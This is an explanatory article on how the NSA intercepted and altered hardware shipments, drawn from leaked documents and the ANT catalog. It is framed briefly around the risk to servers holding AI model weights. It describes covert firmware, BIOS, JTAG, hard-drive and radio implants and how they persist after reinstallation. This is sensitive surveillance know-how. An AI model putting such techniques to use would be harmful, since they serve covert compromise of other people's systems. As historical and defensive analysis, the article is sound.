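# NSA interception and alteration of hardware shipments, and what it shows about the risk to AI hardware

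## What is hardware interdiction, and how did the NSA's practice become known?

Hardware interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way from seller to buyer in order to alter it secretly and send it on. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks, did this to servers, routers and other equipment bound for foreign targets. Agency staff diverted shipments to a workshop, opened them, installed covert access tools, repackaged them and put them back in transit. The practice became known because insiders leaked classified documents, most of them written between 2007 and 2013. Journalists began publishing the relevant ones in December 2013.

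Much of the equipment in those documents carried telephone and internet traffic. The servers that now train and run AI models also pass through many hands between factory and data centre. They hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. How much the owners of these servers can learn from the older record depends first on what the NSA did and where the evidence for it comes from.

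### What sets interdiction apart

Interdiction is one kind of supply chain attack, a broad term for inserting malicious hardware or software into a product before it reaches the target. *Everybody Does It*, The Intercept's review of classified documents on such attacks, distinguishes interdiction from factory tampering, in which the attacker alters equipment during design or manufacture. Bloomberg Businessweek alleged factory tampering in October 2018, when it reported that Chinese operatives had planted microchips on server motherboards at the plant. The companies in the story denied it. A chip added on a production line may end up with any customer, and every extra copy is another chance of discovery, whereas an intercepted parcel has a known addressee. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that an attack at the design or manufacturing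 stage is plausible but highly risky for the attacker, who usually has safer options.

Interdiction also requires no help from the manufacturer, only access to the parcel. The NSA did seek such help elsewhere. Under a programme called SENTRY OWL, it worked with foreign companies to make their products exploitable. Der Spiegel's reporters, who saw NSA tools for products from Cisco, Dell, Juniper and Huawei, found nothing in the documents to suggest that these companies had helped the NSA or known about the tools. The security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted that finding in *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* and agreed that the companies had not collaborated in this particular programme.

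*Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (Der Spiegel, 2013) reported that the NSA's hackers placed by far the majority of their implants over the internet, and cited a US intelligence budget that projected about 85,000 infiltrated computers worldwide by the end of 2013. The hackers sent deceptive emails, which worked less than 1% of the time, or used a family of tools called QUANTUM to redirect a target's web browser to an NSA server, which in some missions worked up to 80% of the time. Both techniques depend on a person who opens messages or visits websites, which a router in a telephone company's backbone doesn't do. According to a 2007 NSA presentation that The Intercept reviewed, the agency used supply chain operations to get into "isolated or complex networks", so interdiction looks like a method for targets that were hard to reach by other means. It still involves remote hacking, because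 operators use the altered device from a distance once it is running.

### Implants, beacons and firmware

An implant is software, firmware or a hardware part that someone has covertly added to a device to give an outsider access. A beacon is an implant that contacts its operator from inside the target's network so that the operator can gain further access. Firewalls commonly block uninvited connections from outside but let many outgoing ones through, so a beacon is more likely to make contact than an implant that waits for its operator to connect. The operators also learn from the signal that the equipment has been unpacked and is in use.

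Firmware is software stored on a device's own chips, where it runs below the operating system. Hard drives and network cards each have their own, and Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, told The Intercept that a modern server has dozens of components with firmware. The BIOS, or UEFI in its newer form, is the firmware on a motherboard chip that starts the computer before the operating system loads. An implant in the BIOS therefore runs before ordinary security software and remains after the owner erases the hard drive and reinstalls the operating system.

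The NSA's documents use the term "persistence" for an implant's ability to survive reboots, reinstallation or upgrades. Schneier reproduced Der Spiegel's example of FEEDTROUGH, a tool for Juniper firewalls that kept other NSA implants in place "across reboots and software upgrades". Persistence is particularly valuable in interdiction because a careful buyer may wipe a new server or load a different software version before connecting it. That could remove an implant stored only on the disk before it had sent back any data.

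### Tailored Access Operations

The NSA unit behind these operations was Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking arm. Der Spiegel dates its creation to 1997, but Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA in 2000, has written that it got its name and structure only in the last days of that year. The agency later renamed it Computer Network Operations in a reorganisation that began in 2016. It restored the old name in July 2026, as The Record reported in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*. Accounts written between the two changes, including The Intercept's, give Computer Network Operations as the unit's current name.

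TAO was a large operation when the documents were written. Der Spiegel reported that it gained access to 258 targets in 89 countries in the mid-2000s and carried out 279 operations in 2010. When the magazine asked about the unit, NSA officials called it "a unique national asset" and described its work as computer network exploitation in support of foreign intelligence. They declined to discuss specific allegations.

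Three parts of TAO matter for interdiction:

- **Access Operations** (internal designator S326) did the physical work. Its staff handled the diverted equipment at what the NSA called load stations, the workshops where they installed the implants.
- **The Remote Operations Center** (S321) housed hackers who worked over networks. It supported the installations, and it was presumably the part of TAO that took over when a beacon called in.
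- **The Persistence Division** created the implants.

A 2007 internal page of project ideas for interns shows some of the Persistence Division's interests. One idea was to extend an existing BIOS implant to computers that ran Linux. Others were to write implants for the firmware of Seagate hard drives, and to attach a short-range radio to a drive's serial port and communicate with it through a firmware implant. These were proposals, and the page does not show that anyone built them.

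TAO could deliver a firmware implant in more than one way. The 2007 presentation refers to covert modification of software and firmware over a network "or by physical interdiction", and credits the two methods together with some of the most significant successes of US spy agencies. So a leaked description of an implant, however detailed, is not by itself evidence that anyone opened a parcel to install it.

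### The order of disclosure

Der Spiegel published the first public account of interdiction on 29 December 2013, in a short passage of a long article on TAO. The passage used the term "load stations" and described agents carefully opening packages to add malware or hardware. An accompanying article by Jacob Appelbaum, Judith Horchert and Christian Stöcker presented the ANT catalog, a set of product sheets from 2008 and 2009 that describe tools available to TAO. (Der Spiegel guessed that "ANT" stood for Advanced or Access Network Technology, but nobody outside the agency is sure.) Forty-nine sheets became public. Appelbaum, a journalist, security researcher and activist, explained many of the tools at a hackers' conference in Hamburg on 30 December. Cisco's *Comment on Der Spiegel articles about NSA TAO Organization* (2013) appeared on the day of the first articles, and the company updated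 it when the magazine published more on the 30th.

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published more direct evidence with his book *No Place to Hide*. It was a June 2010 article, usually called a memo, from the internal NSA news site SIDtoday, in which a member of the agency explained interdiction to colleagues, with photographs. The Intercept, which Greenwald co-founded, wrote in its later review that much of the reporting on US supply chain attacks came from this one document.

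In October 2014 The Intercept published "Core Secrets", a story based on a top-secret briefing about the NSA's most closely held programmes, including SENTRY OWL and SENTRY OSPREY. Under SENTRY OSPREY, the agency used human agents to support its electronic spying, sometimes by getting them physically close to equipment. In January 2015 Der Spiegel republished the June 2010 memo with fewer redactions but no new analysis, so some of its details attracted little notice.

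The last substantial addition to the public record came in January 2019, after the Bloomberg controversy, when The Intercept searched the Snowden documents for everything on supply chains. It published some of them for the first time, including a slide on another successful interdiction. Two months later it closed its archive. A news outlet last published a document from the collection on 29 May 2019, according to Libroot's *What happened to the Snowden archive* (2026), a history by a group that preserves the files. Some of the older material has since started to disappear from the web. *The Libroot collective launched a new archive containing all the Snowden files* (2026), a post on the intelligence weblog Electrospaces, describes the group's effort to gather the published files in one place.

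### Who leaked the memo and the catalog

The memo and the catalog are the two most important documents on the subject. The memo came from the files that Edward Snowden took from the NSA, and writers often treat the catalog as part of those files too. Snowden started work as a systems administrator at the NSA's Hawaii centre in March 2012. There he built Heartbeat, a program that gathered documents from internal networks and made them easy for employees to read. He wrote in his memoir that nearly all the documents he later disclosed came through Heartbeat. The memo was an article from an internal news site, the sort of document Heartbeat would collect. According to Libroot, Snowden gave the documentary filmmaker Laura Poitras and the journalist Barton Gellman the keys to an encrypted archive of about 50,000 documents on 21 May 2013, and Poitras gave Greenwald a copy on 1 June.

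The catalog probably came from someone other than Snowden. It was natural to assume he was the source, because it appeared at the height of his disclosures, in a magazine that was publishing his files, and Poitras had contributed to the reporting on TAO. But Der Spiegel never attributed the catalog to him. Greenwald pointed this out on the day of publication, in a message preserved by the document archive Cryptome, and added that he had no part in the article. News outlets normally made it clear when a document came from Snowden. Yet in both December articles and the files published with them, the weblog Electrospaces found only one item, a slide about an NSA server system, that Der Spiegel had credited to the Snowden files (*Are the Shadow Brokers identical with the Second Source?*, 2017).

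Silence about a source is weak evidence, since editors can have other reasons for it. James Bamford, who has written several books on the NSA, had unrestricted access to Snowden's archive, searched it with automated tools and found no reference to the catalog. He reported this in a Reuters commentary in August 2016. Fortune (2016) explained that the commentary was mainly about a different leak, in which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun to release NSA hacking code. Bamford suspected that another insider was behind it. His search of the archive may have missed references to the catalog, because automated tools can miss text in scanned pages, and the archive may not have held everything that Snowden copied.

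The NSA's own suspicions help fill the second of these gaps. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in *The Perfect Weapon* (2018) that agency officials did not believe the web crawler Snowden had used to copy files ever touched the catalog, and that they began to look for another culprit. This is a secondhand account of an internal inquiry, but it concerns what Snowden took, while Bamford's search concerned what he handed over. Both suggest that someone else leaked the catalog.

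Schneier had come to the same view earlier, on less evidence. In July 2014 he wrote that he did not believe the catalog came from the Snowden documents, and that there was a second leaker. Greenwald replied that this "seems clear at this point". Techdirt's *Does The XKeyscore Source Code Leak Point To Another NSA Leaker?* records the exchange. The following month, in *The US Intelligence Community has a Third Leaker*, Schneier (2014) grouped the catalog with two other leaks that had surfaced in Germany, one about the surveillance of Chancellor Angela Merkel and one about the rules of an NSA search system. He had also heard privately that the NSA knew of a second leaker. He could cite Snowden's denial that he was the source of the Merkel story and Greenwald's confirmation that the search rules were not in Snowden's files. He had no such statement about the catalog, which he attributed to the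 same person because of the kind of material and how it came out.

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly identified the catalog's source. Schneier guessed that it was an NSA employee or contractor in Germany, or a German intelligence officer with access to NSA documents. Electrospaces noticed that Der Spiegel's December files and a later Shadow Brokers release both contained slides from the NSA's centre in San Antonio, Texas, which hosted a large TAO branch. It suggested that one insider there might have supplied both. It later softened this suggestion, and in 2020 added a report of technical traces that could tie the Shadow Brokers to Russian intelligence.

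## How did the NSA intercept and alter a shipment?

Two internal NSA documents describe particular shipments that the agency intercepted. The June 2010 memo, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's (signals intelligence's) Hardest Targets* (NSA, 2010), sets out the usual procedure and then recounts an operation against Syria's state telecommunications company. A slide prepared for an internal programme review on 24 April 2013 (NSA, 2013) concerns a shipment of equipment for an internet-telephony network. The memo gives more detail about the workshop and what happened after delivery, while the slide gives more about how the agency found an order and prepared to intercept it. Although they describe different operations, together they cover most stages of an interception.

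### The procedure in the June 2010 memo

The memo's author was the chief of Access and Target Development, the division of TAO that looked for ways into a target's systems through physical access. The author was writing for colleagues whose work mostly involved signals and networks thousands of miles away, and described the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The NSA intercepts a shipment of network devices, such as servers or routers, on its way to a target.
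2. It redirects the shipment to a secret location.
3. Staff there open the packages and put beacons into the devices at a load station.
4. They repackage the devices and return them to transit, addressed to the original destination.
5. Some time after delivery, a beacon contacts the NSA's "covert infrastructure", the hidden servers and routers that the agency uses for hacking.
6. Operators use that connection to exploit the device further and to survey the network around it.

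The memo does not explain what the Remote Operations Center contributed to the third step. Its hackers may have had to make sure the beacon would call a server they controlled.

Two photographs accompany the text. One shows staff opening a box with Cisco's name on it and is captioned "Intercepted packages are opened carefully". The other shows a load station, which according to its caption "implants a beacon". The text does not mention Cisco or say that the box was part of the Syrian shipment described a few lines later.

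It is also unclear whether the beacon in the photograph was hardware or firmware. The memo refers only to "beacon implants". Business Insider's *Photos Of The NSA's Secret Workshop Where It Intercepts Packages* relayed a report by Sean Gallagher of Ars Technica, a technology news site, that the pictures show the agency installing beacon firmware. That may well be right, since "load" is a natural word for copying code onto a device, but Der Spiegel had reported that agents at the load stations sometimes fitted hardware components as well as malware. The magazine also described a wider range of goods than the memo's servers and routers, including new computers and accessories ordered by a person, agency or company.

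The author called these operations "some of the most productive" in TAO because they placed access points inside "hard target networks" in advance. The NSA's *Getting the 'Ungettable' Intelligence* (2006), an earlier article on the same internal news site, gives an idea of what TAO meant by a hard target. In it, Teresa Shea, then head of TAO, listed the "very hardest targets" as Russian and Chinese government entities, terrorist targets, the Iranian leadership and several countries' programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Shea did not discuss how TAO had got into their systems, so her list does not show that the NSA opened parcels bound for any of them.

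### The Syrian Telecommunications Establishment

The Syrian Telecommunications Establishment (STE), the state-run operator, is the only buyer that either document identifies. The version of the NSA memo in Greenwald's book ended just after the account of the beacon calling back, and the part about Syria became public only when Der Spiegel later released it.

The NSA knew that STE had ordered the devices for its internet backbone, the high-capacity core of a network that carries traffic from many smaller links. An implant there would be valuable by itself, and the agency expected nothing more. The beacon made contact "after several months", a delay the memo's author did not explain. STE may have taken that long to install the equipment, or the beacon may have been set to wait. The memo mentions several devices but only one beacon that made contact, so the others may have failed, or the staff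 may have altered only one device.

Analysts from TAO's Requirements and Targeting branch then surveyed the network and found that STE's mobile network used the same backbone. A mobile phone reaches the nearest mast by radio, but the operator carries calls and their records onward through its own network. In Syria, some of this traffic evidently passed within reach of the altered device. The author called the new access "a real coup". The NSA had never before exploited STE's mobile network, which used GSM, the most common mobile standard of the time.

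TAO could now copy STE's call detail records automatically. Telecom operators keep these records for billing. They showed whom each subscriber had been in contact with and where the people were, but not what anyone said. An intelligence agency can use such records to work out people's associates and movements, even for people it had no interest in when it copied the records. The memo doesn't give the number of subscribers.

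According to the NSA memo, the access also let the agency obtain call records from other GSM networks in the region, beyond Syria, along with data from GPRS, an early form of mobile internet. It also led the NSA to exploit a GSM switch, the equipment that routes calls, from which it could extract the content of its targets' conversations. The memo does not name the other operators or explain how the NSA got from one network to the next. Mobile companies exchange traffic and billing data when their customers travel, so the NSA may have used those connections. Nothing in the memo suggests that the NSA had intercepted equipment bound for these other companies. If it hadn't, inspecting their own deliveries would not have protected them, because someone else had ordered the altered equipment.

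### An order traced to China

The memo doesn't explain how the NSA learned of STE's order. The 2013 slide does explain how it learned of an order by a different target, whose name is blacked out in the published copy. That target was building a voice-over-IP network, which carries telephone calls as data, and The Intercept described it as a network for classified calls. The NSA categorised the target as traditionally inaccessible and was looking for ways into networks that their owners had kept separate from others.

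Analysts first found detailed plans for the network, then identified the equipment order and traced it through at least one intermediate stage to the vendor in China. They searched intercepted communications with XKEYSCORE, the NSA's search system for internet traffic, and another tool called CloudABR. This turned up several "selectors", which are identifiers, such as email addresses, used to pick out a person's communications. TAO used these leads to get into the computers of "key support personnel". It is unclear from the slide whether these people worked for the buyer, the vendor or someone in between.

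Documents from the compromised computers went to a partner agency and were "critical to duplicate original shipment packing", according to the slide. They recorded what the package was supposed to look like, so the team was at least able to copy it. Meanwhile, the analysts helped draft urgent cables to overseas stations and foreign partners to coordinate operations on the ground, and changed their working hours to collaborate with the stations almost in real time. A joint team from the NSA and another US intelligence agency carried out the interdiction at an overseas location.

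The telephone network may have been out of reach over the internet, but the people who supported it used ordinary computers and email that the NSA could reach, so interdiction in this case depended on remote hacking from the start. A buyer who isolates a sensitive network but discusses its purchase by email leaves the order, the route and the packing list exposed. The Intercept's *Sloppy U.S. Spies Misused a Covert Network for Personal Shopping* describes an earlier NSA effort to follow equipment along this path. By 2005, a programme called MASTERSHAKE was gathering data on satellite modems "from manufacturer to Internet café installation", although its purpose was to locate users.

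The NSA's gains from the 2013 operation are less certain than those in the Syrian case. The Intercept called the attack successful and reported that the agency had implanted beacons. According to the NSA slide, the team intercepted the shipment and analysts learned "with high granularity" how the target bought its hardware, which put the agencies in a good position for "future opportunities". The slide does not mention a beacon calling back or intelligence from inside the telephone network. The operation may have been too recent for either, since STE's equipment took months to make contact.

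### Partners and reach

The memo's author thanked "Intelligence Community partners" without naming them. Based on other documents, they might have been the CIA and the FBI. Der Spiegel reported that TAO relied on both agencies, which had informants on location, for operations that needed physical access. The FBI could provide a jet to fly TAO's technicians to a target, where they might finish in half an hour and leave. That report describes physical operations in general, and a team that works on a parcel in a warehouse may not need to go near the target.

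Target Exploitation (TAREX) is the programme most clearly linked to interdiction, and it supplied the human agents for SENTRY OSPREY. The NSA's *Target Exploitation Classification Guide* (2012), which set out how secret each fact about the programme was, traces TAREX's origins to a Second World War committee. The NSA established, funded and directed TAREX's activities, and the US Army's Intelligence and Security Command acted as its executive agent. Some TAREX staff worked inside the human-intelligence operations of the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency.

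The guide lists supply-chain and hardware-implant operations among TAREX's activities. Two years earlier, the NSA's *Computer Network Exploitation (CNE) Classification Guide* (2010) had defined supply-chain operations as "interdiction activities that focus on modifying equipment" in a target's supply chain. Without that definition, the term could also cover tampering at a factory. If the NSA used the term consistently, TAREX either intercepted shipments itself or helped others do so.

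TAREX had a permanent presence in Beijing, South Korea and Germany, and some of its personnel worked under cover at US embassies. The Intercept pointed out that all three countries are home to large makers of telecommunications equipment. TAREX staff may have been posted there to gain access to that equipment, especially as the vendor in the 2013 case was in China, but there are other reasons to have people in these places. For instance, the German contingent shared a site with the NSA's European headquarters. The guide does not describe what the staff in any of the three countries did, and TAREX had plenty of other work. Anthony Shaffer, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, described TAREX teams in Afghanistan as two or three people who gathered intelligence at close quarters.

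The Special Collection Service, which the NSA and CIA ran jointly from US diplomatic buildings, offered many more locations. Its slide deck *Pacific SIGDEV Conference March 2011* (2011) advertises a "home field advantage in adversary's space" and includes TAO, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency in a chart of partnerships. The Intercept reported that the presentation counted 80 sites and referred to supply-chain "opportunities" there, and took this as a sign that the two agencies conducted such attacks from embassies and consulates around the world. The evidence for that broad conclusion is thin. The service was explaining to other intelligence officers how useful its sites could be, and the reference to opportunities does not show that any attacks took place. The slides do show that US agencies already had staff and equipment close to many of the places through which a shipment might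 pass.

Foreign governments also helped, at least in 2013. The NSA briefed "third party partners" on the telephone-network operation and asked foreign partners to help coordinate the work on the ground. "Third party" is the NSA's term for cooperating agencies outside its close alliance with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The slide doesn't identify the partners or their tasks, but a partner with authority over a port or an airport could make a diversion much easier to arrange.

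### Which networks justified the effort

An operation that needs analysts, hackers, a field team and several governments is expensive, which is another reason to think the NSA kept it for difficult targets. The main evidence is still the NSA's *Tailored Access Operations 2007* (2007), the presentation in which The Intercept found the phrase "isolated or complex networks". Despite the title, someone probably assembled the presentation in 2011, reusing some older slides, because the cover gives a declassification date of 1 April 2036 and the NSA normally set that date 25 years ahead. The classification markings cite a manual of 8 January 2007, but so do those on the June 2010 memo, so they don't show that the presentation dates from 2007. It therefore probably describes TAO at about the time of the Syrian operation.

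The phrase comes from an organisation chart, where it explains the purpose of TAO's hardware and firmware implants. TAO also installed implants remotely, so the phrase doesn't apply only to interdiction. Other slides in the NSA presentation support the same reading more directly. The memo's author headed a division that focused on "hard targets and isolated networks", and its parent branch stepped in "when conventional collection methods prove ineffective".

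STE's backbone was complex, with a great deal of equipment and traffic, but it was connected to the internet, so a beacon could call out. The 2013 telephone network was segregated. If its owner had cut it off completely, intercepting a shipment could still have put an implant inside, but the implant's beacon would have had no path to the NSA's servers. The operators would have needed another way to get data out, such as a radio link or a person on site. TAO was familiar with this problem, since its Field Operations Division developed "data exfiltration solutions" for isolated networks, but the slide does not explain how the team dealt with it.

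### What the documents leave out

The NSA's secrecy rules help explain why these accounts are so general. Under the 2010 NSA guide, the fact that the agency conducted supply-chain operations was classified as secret, one level below top secret. Descriptions of the tools used in these operations, including how staff concealed them, were top secret, while similar details about a remote hacking tool could be just secret. Some information was further restricted to people on special access lists. A writer for the internal news site could celebrate a success without revealing much of the method.

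Neither the memo nor the slide mentions a courier, a freight forwarder or a customs office, which leaves the carriers' role unclear. A shipping company might have handed over the parcels willingly or under a government order, or agents might have taken them without its knowledge. The 2004 draft briefing behind "Core Secrets" refers to undercover NSA personnel in connection with "specific commercial entities". The Intercept could not establish whether these were American or foreign companies, and nothing ties them to shipping.

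The documents also don't mention tamper-evident tape, numbered seals or screws that show marks when turned, though the 2013 team could copy the packing because it had the paperwork. It is not known how long a shipment was out of transit, so it is unclear whether a buyer who watched the tracking information might have noticed.

The legal basis is the hardest part to reconstruct. The closest thing to a statement of it in the documents is a line in the NSA guide to TAREX that places the programme under "dual SIGINT authority and US Army HUMINT authority" (HUMINT is intelligence from human sources). In February 2012 the NSA corrected the guide to call TAREX's human-intelligence collection "clandestine" instead of "covert", because only the CIA could conduct covert activity. Rules of this kind divide work among agencies but don't settle whether staff needed a warrant to open a parcel, which could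 depend on where they opened it and who owned it. The 2013 team worked overseas, but the "secret location" in the memo might have been inside the United States.

In 2014, The Intercept asked the NSA about the wider group of programmes but could not determine what oversight, if any, Congress or the courts had exercised. The NSA replied that it "conducts targeted operations to counter increasingly agile adversaries" and cited Presidential Policy Directive 28, which requires the agency's policies to take account of global trade and an open internet. President Obama issued that directive in January 2014, after both of the documented interceptions.

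## How did the implants in the ANT catalog work?

The June 2010 memo mentions "beacon implants" without describing one, but the ANT catalog goes into more detail. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights group, posted a copy on its page *NSA's Spy Catalogue* (2013), which says that other NSA employees could order tools from the catalog. Each sheet in the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) covers one product, usually with a short description, a diagram, a status line and a price. The sheets give the developers' account of what the tools were supposed to do, with very little about results from operations. One exception is the sheet for NIGHTSTAND, a Wi-Fi attack tool, which reports successful attacks from as far as eight miles away under ideal conditions.

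Most of the ANT tools relevant to shipped computers and routers were meant to restore separate spying software if the owner deleted it. The spying software ran in the operating system, where it could read files and use the network. The tools that restored it consisted of code, and sometimes a hardware part, placed deeper in the machine, and did little or no spying themselves. Der Spiegel, quoted by Boing Boing (2013), reported that ANT's developers believed this approach could give them permanent access. The products differed mainly in where the deeper part sat and how an operator could reach it.

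### The BIOS of a Dell server

DEITYBOUNCE sat in the BIOS of Dell PowerEdge servers. A tool called ARKSTREAM replaced the BIOS with an altered version containing DEITYBOUNCE and an installer for the spying software. When someone switched the server on, DEITYBOUNCE could run the installer while Windows was loading. The operator chose how often this happened. A reader commenting on Schneier's *DEITYBOUNCE* (2014) pointed out that when malware acts only occasionally, its behavior is hard to reproduce, which makes it hard to catch.

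The tool relied on System Management Mode, a feature of Intel-compatible processors intended for tasks such as power control. When a particular interrupt signal arrives, the processor suspends the operating system, runs code that the BIOS has placed in a reserved area of memory, and then resumes the operating system. The operating system can't normally read that memory. Security software running inside the operating system is suspended too, so it has little chance of detecting the code.

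The NSA sheet for DEITYBOUNCE lists only four PowerEdge models (the 1850, 2850, 1950 and 2950), six BIOS versions and three versions of Windows. BIOS code depends on the motherboard, and a bad rewrite can leave a server unable to start, so ANT presumably had to develop and test the tool for each combination. Knowing about an order in advance would therefore have helped the NSA check whether it had an implant that would work on the model ordered, as well as find the parcel.

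But installation could be easy. During an interdiction, a "non-technical operator" could install DEITYBOUNCE from a USB stick.

### An HP server with a hidden radio

ANT made IRONCHEF for the HP ProLiant DL380 G5 server (the sheet has "380DL"). IRONCHEF used System Management Mode to exchange data with an added piece of hardware, WAGONBED, which gave the NSA a two-way radio connection to the machine. WAGONBED connected to the server through I2C, a two-wire link that circuit boards use for small components such as temperature sensors.

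Suppose a target orders one of these servers and the NSA intercepts it. Staff put IRONCHEF in the BIOS, attach WAGONBED and install a software implant, which starts working when the buyer begins to use the server. Some months later an administrator reinstalls the operating system. This deletes the software implant, but IRONCHEF is still in the BIOS and WAGONBED is still attached. An operator at a listening post makes contact by radio and uses IRONCHEF to get back into the server. The operator then finds out why the software implant disappeared and reinstalls it.

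Finding out why is a sensible precaution. If the administrator was only doing a routine upgrade, the operator loses nothing by restoring the software. If the owner had found the implant and removed it on purpose, a fresh copy would give the owner a second chance to study it. DEITYBOUNCE ran on a preset schedule, so the operator had no such chance to investigate first.

The NSA sheet gives no range for the radio, so it is unclear how close the listening post had to be. Its diagram shows several implanted machines on a closed network that belong to a covert network called CRUMPET, so a signal may have been able to pass from one machine to the next before it left the building. Data may also have left through CROSSBEAM, which a separate sheet describes as a module that joins a modified mobile-phone component to a WAGONBED board and sends data over an ordinary GSM network. However, CROSSBEAM was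 mainly for collecting voice, and neither sheet mentions using it with a server.

The exact connection inside the server is also uncertain. Iain Moffat, a reader of Schneier's blog, noted that HP's servers ran their I2C sensor link through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer inside a server that lets administrators control it remotely. He suggested that IRONCHEF might have reached the radio through the BMC, in which case a search from the server's main operating system would have missed it. Another reader, who had a DL380 G5, reported that its operating system detected no I2C link. This fits Moffat's idea but doesn't confirm it, since neither reader had seen an implanted machine.

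The NSA may also never have used IRONCHEF before the sheet appeared in July 2008. The sheet's status line is "Ready for Immediate Delivery", whereas the DEITYBOUNCE sheet has "Released / Deployed" before those words.

### Debug ports and expansion slots

GODSURGE attacked two of the same Dell models as DEITYBOUNCE, the PowerEdge 1950 and 2950, but did so through JTAG, an interface engineers use to test circuit boards. iTnews' *Dell, others named in NSA spying program* explained that engineers normally use JTAG to look for bugs in the BIOS or other firmware, but that it can also rewrite the BIOS from scratch. On many processors, a JTAG connection can also halt the processor and change what is in memory, so it gives an attacker control from below the operating system.

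The software, GODSURGE, ran on a hardware part called FLUXBABBITT. When the server started, GODSURGE used the JTAG connection to the Xeon processor to install an implant. According to NSA Playset, a project that builds open versions of the catalog's tools, FLUXBABBITT connected to a "depopulated" JTAG header, meaning the finished board had the contacts but not the connector. Someone had to open the server and attach the part to those contacts, which takes skill and a workshop. The price was $500, including installation.

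When Appelbaum presented the catalog in Hamburg, he asked the audience whether Dell's debug interface was "a bug or a backdoor". Manufacturers need such an interface during development and repair, and they often leave the contacts on boards they sell. A JTAG header is therefore weak evidence that Dell had helped anyone.

GINSU was for desktop computers and was much less limited to specific models. It worked with a hardware implant called BULLDOZER on any desktop PC that had at least one PCI connector, the standard slot for expansion cards at the time, and ran one of several versions of Windows, from the 9x series to Vista. The operator could set GINSU to restore the spying software, called KONGUR, at the next restart if an upgrade or reinstallation of Windows removed it.

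The sheet does not explain how GINSU did this. Readers of Schneier's *GINSU* (2014) suggested a plausible method. When a PC starts, its BIOS looks for extra startup code on the expansion cards and runs it before Windows loads. A network card, for example, might need such code to start the computer from a server. Code on BULLDOZER could have run at the same stage and changed Windows as it started, without storing anything on the disk.

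The readers disagreed about whether BULLDOZER was an ordinary card that the NSA had modified or a replacement for the slot itself, which would be much harder for a buyer to notice. The diagram on the NSA sheet includes a transmitter and receiver, so BULLDOZER may also have had a radio, but the text does not mention one.

### Hard drives

IRATEMONK was an altered version of a hard drive's firmware. When a PC of this period started from its disk, it first read the master boot record, a short piece of code at the beginning of the disk. A drive with IRATEMONK supplied substitute code, which ran before the operating system and could reinstall the spying software. Erasing the disk did not remove IRATEMONK, because the firmware is stored outside the area that a computer normally reads and writes.

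The NSA sheet covers Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung drives in desktops and laptops that did not use RAID, a way of combining several disks. Two of the NSA's general-purpose spying programs, UNITEDRAKE and STRAITBIZARRE, could load the altered firmware with the help of another tool. In 2007 the Persistence Division proposed firmware implants for Seagate drives as a project for interns. By June 2008 ANT listed a product for all four makes as deployed, although it isn't clear whether the interns' project was connected to it.

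SWAP was stored partly in the BIOS and partly on the hard disk. A tool called ARKSTREAM rewrote the BIOS, and another called TWISTEDKILT wrote to the Host Protected Area, a section of the disk hidden from the operating system, where computer makers kept things like recovery software. ANT probably used the disk as well because BIOS chips of the time had little free space. Like DEITYBOUNCE, SWAP ran before the operating system loaded and then released the installer. It worked on more operating systems than DEITYBOUNCE, supporting Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris as well as Windows. Replacing the disk would have removed the part of SWAP stored there, but not the altered BIOS.

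### Plugs and sockets

COTTONMOUTH-I was an implant inside a USB plug. The plug contained a tiny computer called TRINITY, a radio called HOWLERMONKEY, some switches and a USB hub. The hub presumably let the plug keep working normally while the implant shared the connection. COTTONMOUTH-I could load attack software onto the computer it was plugged into and exchange data with the STRAITBIZARRE program through a covert channel in the USB connection. It could then send and receive by radio, which let operators reach a computer with no internet connection. They could also reprogram the implant after installation. ANT had another version, called MOCCASIN, that was permanently attached to a keyboard.

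COTTONMOUTH-II and COTTONMOUTH-III moved the electronics into sockets on the computer. COTTONMOUTH-II was a double USB socket with wires to a long-range relay elsewhere in the case. COTTONMOUTH-III was a combined network and USB socket, with a radio that could reach the relay or another COTTONMOUTH device.

FIREWALK fitted into the same kind of combined socket but attacked the network. It copied the Ethernet traffic that passed through, filtered it and sent it out by radio, and it could insert traffic of its own. The NSA could use it to create a private tunnel between the target's network and the Remote Operations Center. The radio link bypassed the firewall, so the firewall's rules would not have affected it. The NSA sheet does not mention any software on the computer. If FIREWALK needed none, a buyer could have replaced every disk and reinstalled all the firmware without disturbing it.

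These devices shared parts. TRINITY combined a processor, memory and a reprogrammable chip in a single module small enough for implants with little space. It followed what the sheet calls the "TAO standard implant architecture", as did two similar modules, MAESTRO-II and JUNIORMINT. The HOWLERMONKEY radio used commercially available components, and ANT changed the shape of its circuit board to fit each implant. The board for FIREWALK measured 16 by 16 millimetres. ANT could reuse the computer and radio, so developing a new implant mostly meant finding somewhere to hide them and working out how to connect them.

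ANT offered much simpler devices for targets that the NSA could place equipment near. RAGEMASTER was a $30 device for the cable between a computer and its monitor, usually hidden in the bulge that suppresses interference. It tapped the wire that carried the red part of the picture. A portable radar unit aimed a radio signal at the cable, and the reflection carried enough of the picture for staff to see what was on the screen. Similar reflectors picked up keystrokes or the sound in a room. They used very little power and sent out a useful signal only when the radar was on.

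SOMBERKNAVE was a software implant for Windows XP that could connect a computer on an isolated network to the NSA without any added hardware. It took over the computer's Wi-Fi adapter when the owner wasn't using it, then contacted the NSA's Remote Operations Center through any suitable access point in range. It therefore worked only on computers that had Wi-Fi and were near an available access point.

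### Routers and firewalls

Nine sheets cover routers and firewalls from Cisco, Juniper and Huawei. These devices often connect directly to the internet, so an operator may be able to contact an implant from outside without waiting for a beacon, which can be an advantage over an implant in an office computer. HALLUXWATER, for Huawei's Eudemon firewalls, used this connection by adding a back door to the routine that handled incoming packets. An operator could then read and change the firewall's memory or run code on it. The implant survived upgrades of the operating system and automatic upgrades of the startup firmware.

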